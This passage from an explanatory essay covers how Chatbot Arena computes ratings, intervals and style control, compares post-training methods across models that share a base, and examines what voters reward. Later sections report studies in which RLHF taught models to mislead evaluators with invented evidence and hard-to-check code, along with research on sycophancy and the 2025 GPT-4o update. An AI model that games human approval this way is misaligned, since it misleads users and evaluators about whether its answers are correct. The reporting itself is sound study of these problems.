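For its first week, the site favoured pairs of models that its developers expected to be evenly matched, then switched to choosing pairs uniformly. Chiang and colleagues later designed a rule that favours pairs where another vote would reduce uncertainty most. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, but Arena can show new and leading models more often.

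Uneven pairing can change the ratings even if no win rate changes. If A and B in the earlier example had met 1,000 times instead of 100, with A still winning 60%, the fit would match that result more closely and the other two less closely. A's lead over B would fall from 86 points to 73, and B's lead over C would rise to 92.

To prevent this, Arena gives less weight to votes from pairs it matches often. In the example, each A–B vote would count a tenth as much as the others, which would bring A's lead back to 86 points. Chiang and colleagues' version divides each vote's contribution to the likelihood by the probability of choosing that pair. Arena improved its reweighting in July 2025, partly because new models have few votes and retired models can't receive more.

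Reweighting also makes the ratings more uncertain. If a pair of models has only a few votes and each counts heavily, a few unusual votes can change the ratings a lot.

### Confidence intervals and ranks

A different sample of votes would have given slightly different ratings, so Arena calculates a 95% confidence interval around each one. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rating. Arena originally used bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing votes at random from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the ratings each time to see how much they vary. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. Chiang and colleagues recommend a "sandwich" formula, which remains valid even when Bradley–Terry is only an approximation, in which case the interval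 is for the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rating.

A rough calculation shows how many votes this takes. Ignoring ties and reweighting, suppose a new model has $n$ votes against opponents whose ratings are already well known, and its win rate is $p$. The standard error of its rating is about

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For an evenly matched model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, that is about 22 points either way. With 10,000 votes it is about 7 points. Against much stronger or weaker opponents the interval is wider, because most of the results are predictable and reveal little.

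Two models' ratings can be too close to rank them with confidence. In a sample leaderboard from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public release of its rating code, OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 1,079 (interval 1,073 to 1,086), and the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT had a rating of 1,078 (interval 1,071 to 1,085).

Arena now gives each model both a rank, based on its rating alone, and a rank spread. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can give an odd result:

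| Invented model | Rating | 95% interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,050 | 1,044–1,056 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,042 | 1,036–1,048 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1,034 | 1,028–1,040 | 3 | 2–3 |

A's and C's spreads both include 2, so they count as tied, even though C's whole interval is below A's. The intervals are a better guide than the spreads for comparing two particular models. But neither accounts for the possibility that Arena's voters differ from the people a reader cares about, and more votes from the same kind of voter wouldn't fix that.

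### Adding corrections to the fit

In the basic formula, votes depend only on the two models' strengths, but other things affect votes in practice. When Arena began counting battles that start from direct chats, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left in those battles. These voters also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

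Arena corrected for both by adding covariates, which are extra terms in the regression that describe the circumstances of a battle. If $p$ is the chance that the left-hand model wins, one way to write the expanded formula on the Elo scale is

$$400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p} = R_{\text{left}} - R_{\text{right}} + aD + bS$$

Here $D$ is 1 for a battle that began as a direct chat and 0 otherwise. $S$ is 1 if only the left-hand model comes from the same organisation as the model in the earlier conversation, −1 if only the right-hand model does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates $a$, $b$ and the ratings together from the votes.

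Suppose being on the left adds 35 points, enough to turn an even contest into a 55% chance of winning, and a shared organisation adds 28. If a model has both advantages but is 20 points weaker than its opponent, the right-hand side adds up to 43, and people should choose the weaker model 56% of the time. Those votes would raise its rating if the extra terms were left out, but with the terms included, the fit can still place it 20 points lower. The effects can be separated because $a$ and $b$ are the same for every model, while each model's rating also has to fit its battles in other circumstances.

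The first bias should have little effect on the ranking if every model appears on the left about half the time. The second is more serious because it could raise the ratings of a company whose models people often choose for direct chats. That company's models would more often be continuing a conversation that one of its own models had been part of. LMArena had seen a sign of this in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did worse in later rounds of a conversation, but less so when the previous winning answer came from another Gemini model.

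Style control uses the same method. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length and for the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. They measured the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length. A 20-token gap is therefore 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Style is harder to correct for than position, because a model's position is unrelated to the quality of its answer, while extra length can be padding or useful explanation. Li and colleagues warn that their method can't fully separate the two, since it relies only on patterns in existing votes. A randomised experiment that varied length while keeping the content the same would provide better evidence.

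### Reading the November 2026 ratings

As with a reward model's scores, adding the same constant to every rating doesn't change the predicted win rates, so someone has to choose a reference point. LMArena's 2025 analysis fixed an older open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114, while *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* set the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1,000. The 400 in the formula is also a convention, borrowed from chess. On this scale, a gap of 1 between two reward-model scores, which means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, would be about 174 points.

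For the same reason, you can't subtract a model's rating on one leaderboard from another model's rating on a different one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes this point about ratings from separately fitted arenas. Even within the text leaderboard, comparisons across years rely on long chains of votes. Arena reports that the average rating of its top five models rose from just over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. Many of the early models had been retired before the later ones were added, so the measured rise depends on results against the models in between.

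If two models' ratings on the same leaderboard differ by $d$, the higher-rated model's expected score is $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. The table applies this formula to Gemini 4 Carbon, which was first on 22 November 2026 with a rating of 1,527.

| Opponent | Rating | Gap | Carbon's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (8th) | 1,502 | 25 | 53.6% |
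| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 34 | 54.9% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

The top-ranked model would be expected to score only about 55 points in 100 battles against the fifteenth, counting each tie as half a point. Granite, a small model more than 200 rating points below the leader, should still score about 22 against it.

These percentages assume the two answers have the same style. *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses Arena's rating method in its own experiment, notes that style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. The November ratings come from the default view, so they should be style-controlled. If one model usually writes longer or more heavily formatted answers than its opponent, its actual vote share can differ from the one in the table. Only 7 points separate the top two, so a modest difference in style could change which one people choose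 more often.

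## What does the leaderboard show about models that share a base?

Many models on Arena share a base, so their ratings can serve as natural experiments on training methods, although the training data, voters and opponents often differ too. The ratings suggest that turning a base model into an assistant matters far more to voters than most later refinements do. However, the evidence for the effect of that initial tuning comes from a single untuned model.

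### LLaMA 13B and its descendants

The first leaderboard covered the week from 24 April to 1 May 2023. It included Meta's base model LLaMA 13B and three SFT models that other groups had made from it. Stanford trained Alpaca on instructions with example answers, Berkeley trained Koala for dialogue, and LMSYS trained Vicuna on conversations users had shared. GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 joined a week later.

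The table combines LMSYS's first ratings, the ratings in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), and two sets of Arena ratings from autumn 2026, one with style control and one without. Ratings can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Week 1, 2023 | Week 2, 2023 | Mid-November 2026, style control | Late October 2026, no style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | not yet added | 1,274 | 1,288 ± 5 | 1,206 ± 5 |
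| Vicuna 13B | 1,169 | 1,083 | different base | different base |
| Koala 13B | 1,082 | 1,022 | 1,071 ± 10 | 990 ± 10 |
| Alpaca 13B | 1,008 | 904 | 1,070 ± 11 | 933 ± 11 |
| LLaMA 13B | 932 | 826 | 975 ± 16 | 833 ± 16 |
| StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B | 858 | 906 | 953 ± 13 | 867 ± 13 |

In the second week, Vicuna was rated 257 points above its base model, which corresponds to an expected score of 81% against it. GPT-4 was only 191 points above Vicuna. These gaps are hard to explain if ratings measure capability, because a modest round of SFT would then have added more capability than separated Vicuna from GPT-4, while similar imitation models had gained nothing on MMLU. The gaps are rough, since LMSYS had only 13,000 votes at the time and was still using online Elo, but small errors wouldn't change this conclusion.

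The models' own exam scores show the same mismatch. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists MMLU scores of 47.0 for LLaMA, 48.1 for Alpaca and 44.7 for Koala. Koala scored slightly lower than LLaMA, its base, but its Arena rating was 166 points higher.

The choice of SFT data could matter more than a model's size. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna was rated 1,007, ahead of the 13-billion-parameter Koala (980) and Alpaca (937). All three came from the LLaMA family.

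LLaMA's rating fell by 106 points between the first two weeks, though the model hadn't changed. LMSYS attributed the open models' lower ratings to their losses against the new proprietary models. In online Elo, a model gains the points its opponent loses, so the average rating stayed at about 1,000, and three new models rated well above that pushed most of the others down. The gaps within the LLaMA family changed less. Alpaca's lead over LLaMA went from 76 points to 78, and Koala's went from 150 to 196.

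In Arena's table of 22 November 2026, Koala ranks 415th, Alpaca 416th and LLaMA, their shared base, 426th out of 427. Koala and Alpaca are now practically level only because of style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. It cuts Koala's lead over LLaMA from 157 points to 96 and Alpaca's from 100 to 95. Length and formatting thus seem to explain more than a third of Koala's advantage over LLaMA and almost none of Alpaca's. The adjustment may fit these models poorly, since it relies on votes from all periods and most of those came long after 2023.

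### A tuned model below an untuned one

StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B is the only model ranked below LLaMA, although its developer, Stability AI, had tuned it to act as an assistant. The order is uncertain because the two models' intervals overlap, and StableLM leads by 34 points without style control. In 2023, StableLM was 74 points behind LLaMA in the first week and 80 points ahead in the second.

Even a rough tie is surprising, given how much tuning improved the LLaMA models. The most likely reason is that StableLM started from a much weaker base, which had about half as many parameters as LLaMA 13B and scored 24.4 on MMLU, where random guessing among four options would score about 25. SFT can teach such a model to answer a question instead of continuing it, but the answer will often be wrong. LLaMA had more knowledge to use when its continuation happened to address the request.

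A weak base doesn't always cancel out the benefit of tuning. OpenAssistant's Pythia 12B scored only 27.0 on MMLU, yet its 2026 rating with style control is 49 points above LLaMA's. Voters evidently care a lot about getting an answer at all.

### SFT against RLHF on Llama 2

Vicuna 13B now ranks 393rd, but this is probably not the Vicuna of May 2023. LMSYS listed the original as a LLaMA model with a non-commercial licence, while the current entry has the Llama 2 licence. LMSYS (2023) added Llama 2 in July 2023, and later Vicuna models used it as their base. Comparing the current Vicuna with LLaMA 13B would therefore attribute gains from better pretraining to SFT.

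The change does allow another comparison, between Vicuna and Meta's own RLHF models, Llama 2 Chat.

| Size | Vicuna, style control | Llama 2 Chat, style control | Vicuna, no style control | Llama 2 Chat, no style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,115 ± 9 | 1,108 ± 7 | 1,031 ± 9 | 1,053 ± 7 |
| 13B | 1,142 ± 7 | 1,142 ± 7 | 1,058 ± 7 | 1,084 ± 7 |

Without style control, the RLHF models lead by 22 and 26 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 53–54%. With style control, their lead disappears. Either way, the difference is far smaller than in OpenAI's experiment, where labellers preferred the RLHF model to the SFT model 73% of the time.

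This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, however, because Vicuna was trained to imitate conversations from ChatGPT, which had itself been through RLHF. Meta's SFT model, which would have made a better comparison, isn't on the leaderboard. Arena may also have combined votes for the old and new Vicuna models, as it once did for two versions of GPT-4.

### Another round of preference training

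Several developers took a finished open model, trained it further on preferences and submitted the result. The table compares four of these models with the ones they started from. One developer used SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores an answer by its average log probability per token. The other three used reinforcement learning against a reward model. Ranks are from 22 November and ratings from a few days earlier.

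| Starting model | After more preference training | Change, style control | Change, no style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B IT: 1,267 ± 4 (324th) | Gemma 2 9B IT SimPO: 1,281 ± 7 (314th) | +14 | +20 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct: 1,277 ± 4 (316th) | Athene 70B: 1,307 ± 6 (289th) | +30 | +44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct: 1,293 ± 4 (300th) | Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B: 1,299 ± 8 (298th) | +6 | +22 |
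| OpenChat 3.5: 1,183 ± 10 (368th) | Starling Alpha: 1,168 ± 8 (379th) | −15 | +11 |

A rough margin for each change is the square root of the sum of the two squared half-widths. By that standard, the gains for SimPO (margin 8) and Athene (margin 7) are clear, Nemotron's gain of 6 could be due to chance, and Starling's loss of 15 barely exceeds its margin of 13. Even Athene's 30-point gain corresponds to an expected score of just 54% against the model it came from. Google and Meta had already preference-trained their models, so the first three pairs show the effect of additional preference training.

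In all four pairs, the newer model does better without style control than with it, so part of what voters liked about the extra training was longer or more heavily formatted answers, or something that tends to come with them. Starling is the extreme case. It was slightly ahead of OpenChat in LMSYS's December 2023 ratings, 1,083 to 1,077, and is still ahead in Arena's 2026 ratings without style control, but falls behind with it. Whether Starling is a failure of preference training depends on whether one counts the style as an improvement.

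Preference training doesn't guarantee a higher place among models with the same base, either. OpenChat, Starling, OpenHermes 2.5 and Zephyr Beta all descend from Mistral 7B. OpenHermes's developer used SFT alone, while Zephyr's developers added DPO. OpenHermes is rated 1,176, Zephyr 1,131, and Mistral's own first Instruct version 1,111. The developers used different examples, so this is little evidence about SFT and DPO as methods, but it does show that a good SFT dataset can raise a model's rating more than an extra training stage.

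### Changing the base or changing the developer

Two developers each post-trained the same two Llama 3.1 base models, so readers can compare the effect of the base with that of the post-training recipe.

| Developer | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gain from the larger base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Instruct) | 1,211 ± 4 | 1,293 ± 4 | 82 |
| Ai2 (Tülu 3) | 1,221 ± 11 | 1,286 ± 10 | 65 |

Tülu 3 is 10 points ahead at the smaller size and 7 behind at the larger, and both differences are within the margin of error. The choice between two competent recipes hardly affected the overall rating, while moving to the larger base raised it by 65 to 82 points, depending on the recipe.

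That doesn't hold for every base. DeepSeek released its V3 chat model in December 2024 and a new version in March 2025, with the same base and improved post-training. The first is rated 1,358 and the second 1,395, a gain of 37 points. A developer's first release can evidently leave a lot of room for better post-training.

### Instruct models and reasoning models

Models that reason before answering have mixed results on Arena.

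| Base or model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Instruct: 1,329 ± 6 (257th) | Think: 1,286 ± 7 (312th) | −43 |
| Qwen3-235B 2507 | Instruct: 1,422 ± 3 (136th) | Thinking: 1,400 ± 7 (173rd) | −22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Standard: 1,425 ± 3 (131st) | Thinking: 1,423 ± 4 (135th) | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard: 1,496 ± 3 (13th) | High effort: 1,503 ± 3 (7th) | +7 |
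| DeepSeek-V3 base | V3: 1,358 ± 5 (219th) | R1: 1,398 ± 5 (175th) | +40 |

These pairs test different things. For Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning is a setting on one model, so the comparison shows the effect of extra reasoning with the same training. The extra reasoning adds little or nothing that voters reward. Olmo and Qwen have separately trained versions for reasoning and for direct answers, so their larger gaps could come from any difference in that training, including how the final answers read. Style matters for Qwen, whose Instruct version's lead shrinks from 22 points to 4 without style control.

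R1 is rated 40 points above the original V3 but only 3 points above the March 2025 version, which doesn't reason at length before answering. The 40-point lead is therefore not good evidence for reasoning on its own. Better conventional post-training had caught up with reasoning in voters' preferences, though not necessarily in mathematics.

The most informative comparison may be between two Olmo Think models. After releasing Olmo 3 32B Think in November 2025, Ai2 continued its reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The result was one of two models released as Olmo 3.1 that December, which were Ai2's best so far according to *Olmo 3*. But the original Think model is rated 1,306 ± 8 and ranks 290th, 20 points and 22 places above its successor. The two models share a base, an SFT stage and most of their reinforcement learning. They were released three weeks apart, so a change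 in voters is a less likely explanation for the gap than usual. The longer training probably improved something that Arena's voters seldom ask for or notice, and slightly worsened something that they do.

Ranks distort all these differences. The two Qwen models are 37 places apart but differ by only 22 points, because so many models have ratings in that range. The 95-point gap between LLaMA and Alpaca is only 10 places.

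### What else differs within a pair

Voting dates complicate the comparison because voters and their requests change over time. Such a change is one possible reason GPT-4's June 2023 version had a lower rating. GPT-3.5 offers a partial check because it had a similar update. If voters had become harder to please, the newer GPT-3.5 should have fallen too, but LMSYS rated it 1,112 and the older version 1,106. A general change in voters therefore can't easily explain GPT-4's drop, though a change that affected only the hardest requests still could.

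More recent changes affect only some pairs. Retired models such as Koala and Starling have no votes from the direct-chat battles that Arena began counting in 2026. The number of votes also differs greatly within some pairs. Qwen's Instruct model has about 98,000 votes and its Thinking version about 9,000. The two may have faced different mixes of opponents, which can skew their scores unless the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

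Developers also choose which models to submit. A team has little reason to submit a model that extra training made worse, so the pairs on the leaderboard probably overstate how often such training helps.

The leaderboard's most serious omission is base models. LLaMA 13B appears to be the only one of the 427 models without any post-training, and its place is based on 2,391 votes. Adding solved examples before each prompt might have raised its rating considerably, since this helped GPT-3 in OpenAI's comparisons. The leaderboard has no untuned version of Llama 3, Qwen3 or Olmo 3. Some newer base models were trained on many instructions and answers during mid-training, so the 95-point difference between LLaMA and Alpaca is a poor guide to how voters would rate them.

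## What do voters reward besides correct answers?

Arena's voters usually prefer the more capable of two models, but they also favour long, warm or confident answers and answers that agree with them. They miss many factual errors, especially when an answer sounds confident. A model can therefore gain rating points without becoming more reliable, and training on people's preferences can make this more likely.

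### How well votes match careful judgements

The 2024 *Chatbot Arena* paper describes how LMSYS checked its voters against experts. The researchers randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, serving as the experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The table gives separate figures for the two experts.

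| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voters agreed with experts | Experts agreed with each other | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, voters | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

The experts disagreed with each other mostly on requests with no single right answer. LMSYS attributes most of the remaining gap between voters and experts to voters' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors.

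These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo was much better than both opponents. With ties excluded, someone who chose it every time without reading anything would have agreed with the experts on 83–89% of the battles, more often than the voters did.

The win rates are better evidence that the votes are reliable. Voters and experts ranked the models in the same order, though voters gave GPT-4 Turbo a smaller lead. Converted to Arena's scale, its lead over Llama 2 13B was about 250 points among voters and 330–370 among experts. When voters miss errors, the gap between weak and strong models looks smaller than it is.

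### Length and formatting

By August 2024, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini was, surprisingly, near the top of the leaderboard, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (Li et al., 2024), which introduced style control, found that style partly explained these rankings. The researchers fitted models to the votes with terms for formatting alone, length alone, and both together.

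| Feature | Formatting only | Length only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.267 | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.111 | not included | 0.031 |
| Headings | 0.044 | not included | 0.024 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | not included | 0.019 |

LMSYS normalised the features so that readers could compare their coefficients. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a one-unit advantage in length gives a model a 56% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. That equals a lead of about 43 rating points, while the same advantage in lists equals a lead of about 5. Lists look more important when the regression omits length, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

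Controlling for all four features changed many ranks, both overall and on a selection of hard prompts:

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Two small models that had been level with much larger ones lost the most. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that models pick up style far more easily than knowledge.

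Style control doesn't distinguish useful length from padding. Suppose two models both write answers one unit longer than their opponents'. One works through problems step by step and makes fewer mistakes as a result, while the other adds padding. Style control takes about 43 points off each, because it estimates a single effect of length for the whole leaderboard. The first model loses credit for something that improved its answers. LMSYS gives step-by-step reasoning as an example of something that could increase both length and quality, so some of those 43 points may reflect voters recognising better answers.

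The effect of style on votes also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard and made ratings without style control the default there while it investigated.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival to Arena's leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting, because a slow answer may lose votes regardless of its content. Scale AI sells human-labelled data and has a commercial interest in how people measure models, so its choice of corrections is no more neutral than Arena's.

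### Tone

Arena's original style control covers only length and formatting, so it can't correct for a cheerful tone. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for emojis and for tone on a five-step scale, using a Gemini model to classify each conversation. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers usually lost to every tone except negative. Arena takes this as a sign that people prefer some emotion to a dry, factual reply. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

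These are raw win rates, and tone may be correlated with other differences between answers. In LMArena's example of a negative answer, the model scolds the user for including an unnecessary detail in a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong. A vote against that answer could be due to the error rather than the tone.

When the regression included all the variables, length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral tone −0.026, while emojis had almost no effect of their own. Even so, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell after the correction, and Claude 3.7 rose.

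### Confidence and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording hides errors. They asked five models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions that changed the style of the answers.

Crowdworkers then looked for errors. They were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and earned 60 pence for each pair of answers. The researchers also checked 300 answers. The table shows how many answers each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

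| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers divided their 300 answers among five kinds of instruction, leaving only about 60 for each, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance.

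Overall impressions also affected judgements of accuracy. When the researchers paired an answer with the wrong request, crowdworkers were more likely to call it factually incorrect, although its facts hadn't changed.

In another part of the study, crowdworkers scored 900 answers for overall quality, while a separate group marked ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a single score can hide them. Assertiveness correlated with the quality score at 0.68, but this doesn't show that confidence alone raises scores, because better answers may also sound more confident.

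In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji studied answers with deliberate flaws. Raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji found that asking for separate scores for accuracy and other qualities made language models much better judges of accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments. Asking people to consider accuracy may not be enough if they lack the time or knowledge to check it.

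### Training a model to win approval

Training does not penalize a model for errors that people overlook. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to notice. They further trained 7-billion-parameter SFT models on two tasks.

In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model fitted to Arena votes, and another with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of this task. In the programming task, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests.

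Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correct judgements earned them more money, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the SFT or the RLHF model. The last column of the table covers only questions that both models got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
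|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

The evaluators used the full three minutes for both models on the reading task, and spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs than on the SFT model's, so they hadn't become lazier. After the model was trained on the Arena-based reward, 76% of the evaluators made more mistakes, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

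The RLHF models had become more persuasive. The SFT model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed its errors. The RLHF model gave consistent arguments and supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, including statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the SFT model's program.

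Three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully, so these figures probably overstate how often a patient reader would accept a wrong answer. Arena's voters have no time limit, but they aren't rewarded for being right, and Wen and colleagues suspect that many spend only about a minute.

The experiment covered only two tasks and small models, and its evaluators made only yes-or-no judgements. But when the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often, which shows that the original reward caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning in general.

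### Agreement with the user

People may also prefer an answer because it repeats their own opinion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers used these labels in a regression to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. People were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer. No single feature changed the chance of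 being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so people's choices favored sycophancy only somewhat.

In a harder test, the researchers compared an answer endorsing each of 266 misconceptions with one correcting it. Claude 2's reward model scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction higher when that included an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had selected each endorsement as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary sycophantic answers should be easier to reject.

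Agreement isn't always a fault, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta therefore used a language model to judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied this to 12,759 Arena votes and two other datasets, HH-RLHF (the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used) and Community Alignment (from annotators in five countries). The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

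| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claim | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claim | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The two answers were equally agreeable in just over half of the Arena comparisons. In the rest, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time. Much of this preference was reasonable, since it was also strong when the user had made a valid factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that people generally reward flattery.

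Arena's result for invalid moral claims is more worrying. Voters preferred agreement most strongly in these cases, where a user describes a conflict or defends a moral view and deserves some disagreement. Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only played the part of the user. This may be one reason the crowdworkers favored agreement less in these cases. The answers also came from different models, so an agreeable answer may have been better in other ways.

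### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Four days later it started to withdraw the update. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

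Testing before the release didn't prevent the problem. Offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, programming and chat generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group given the new model with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

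OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Arena's votes are also short-term feedback. Someone who describes a plan to quit a job may enjoy an enthusiastic reply and vote for it, but find out only months later whether the advice was good.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. The episode is clearer evidence that tests of user preference can miss harm. OpenAI, which has far more data than Arena, saw that users liked the model and released it, then decided within days that it was harming them. The company now says it will test for sycophancy and block a release over it even when A/B results look good.

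### A bias that training and ratings share

RLHF and Arena both reward the answers people prefer. If RLHF raters and Arena voters share a weakness, a model that learns to appeal to it will score higher on the leaderboard even if its answers are no better.

Let $u$ be how useful an answer really is, and $b$ the extra appeal it gets from things that don't make it more useful. A voter then responds to

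$$v = u + b$$

Suppose a developer has to choose between two updates to a model, with all effects in rating points:

| Update | Change in usefulness, $u$ | Change in extra appeal, $b$ | Change in rating, $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +5 | +25 |
| B | +5 | +30 | +35 |

Both the leaderboard and a reward model that predicts votes perfectly will favour B, even though A makes the model more useful. Collecting more votes would only make the 35 and 25 figures more precise. To discover the mistake, the developer needs a measure with different weaknesses, such as an exam with known answers or ratings from someone who has time to check.

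The two sets of judgements can be the same data, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment with Arena votes. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that a reward model can develop a strong preference for particular formats even when biased examples make up less than 1% of its training data. Models can then exploit such preferences to rank higher on Arena.

Replacing people with a language model doesn't automatically solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a judge model whose scoring instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. This training produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with instructions that played those values down. The effect is modest, and the researchers chose the values because they seemed likely to produce it.

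### Style as part of quality

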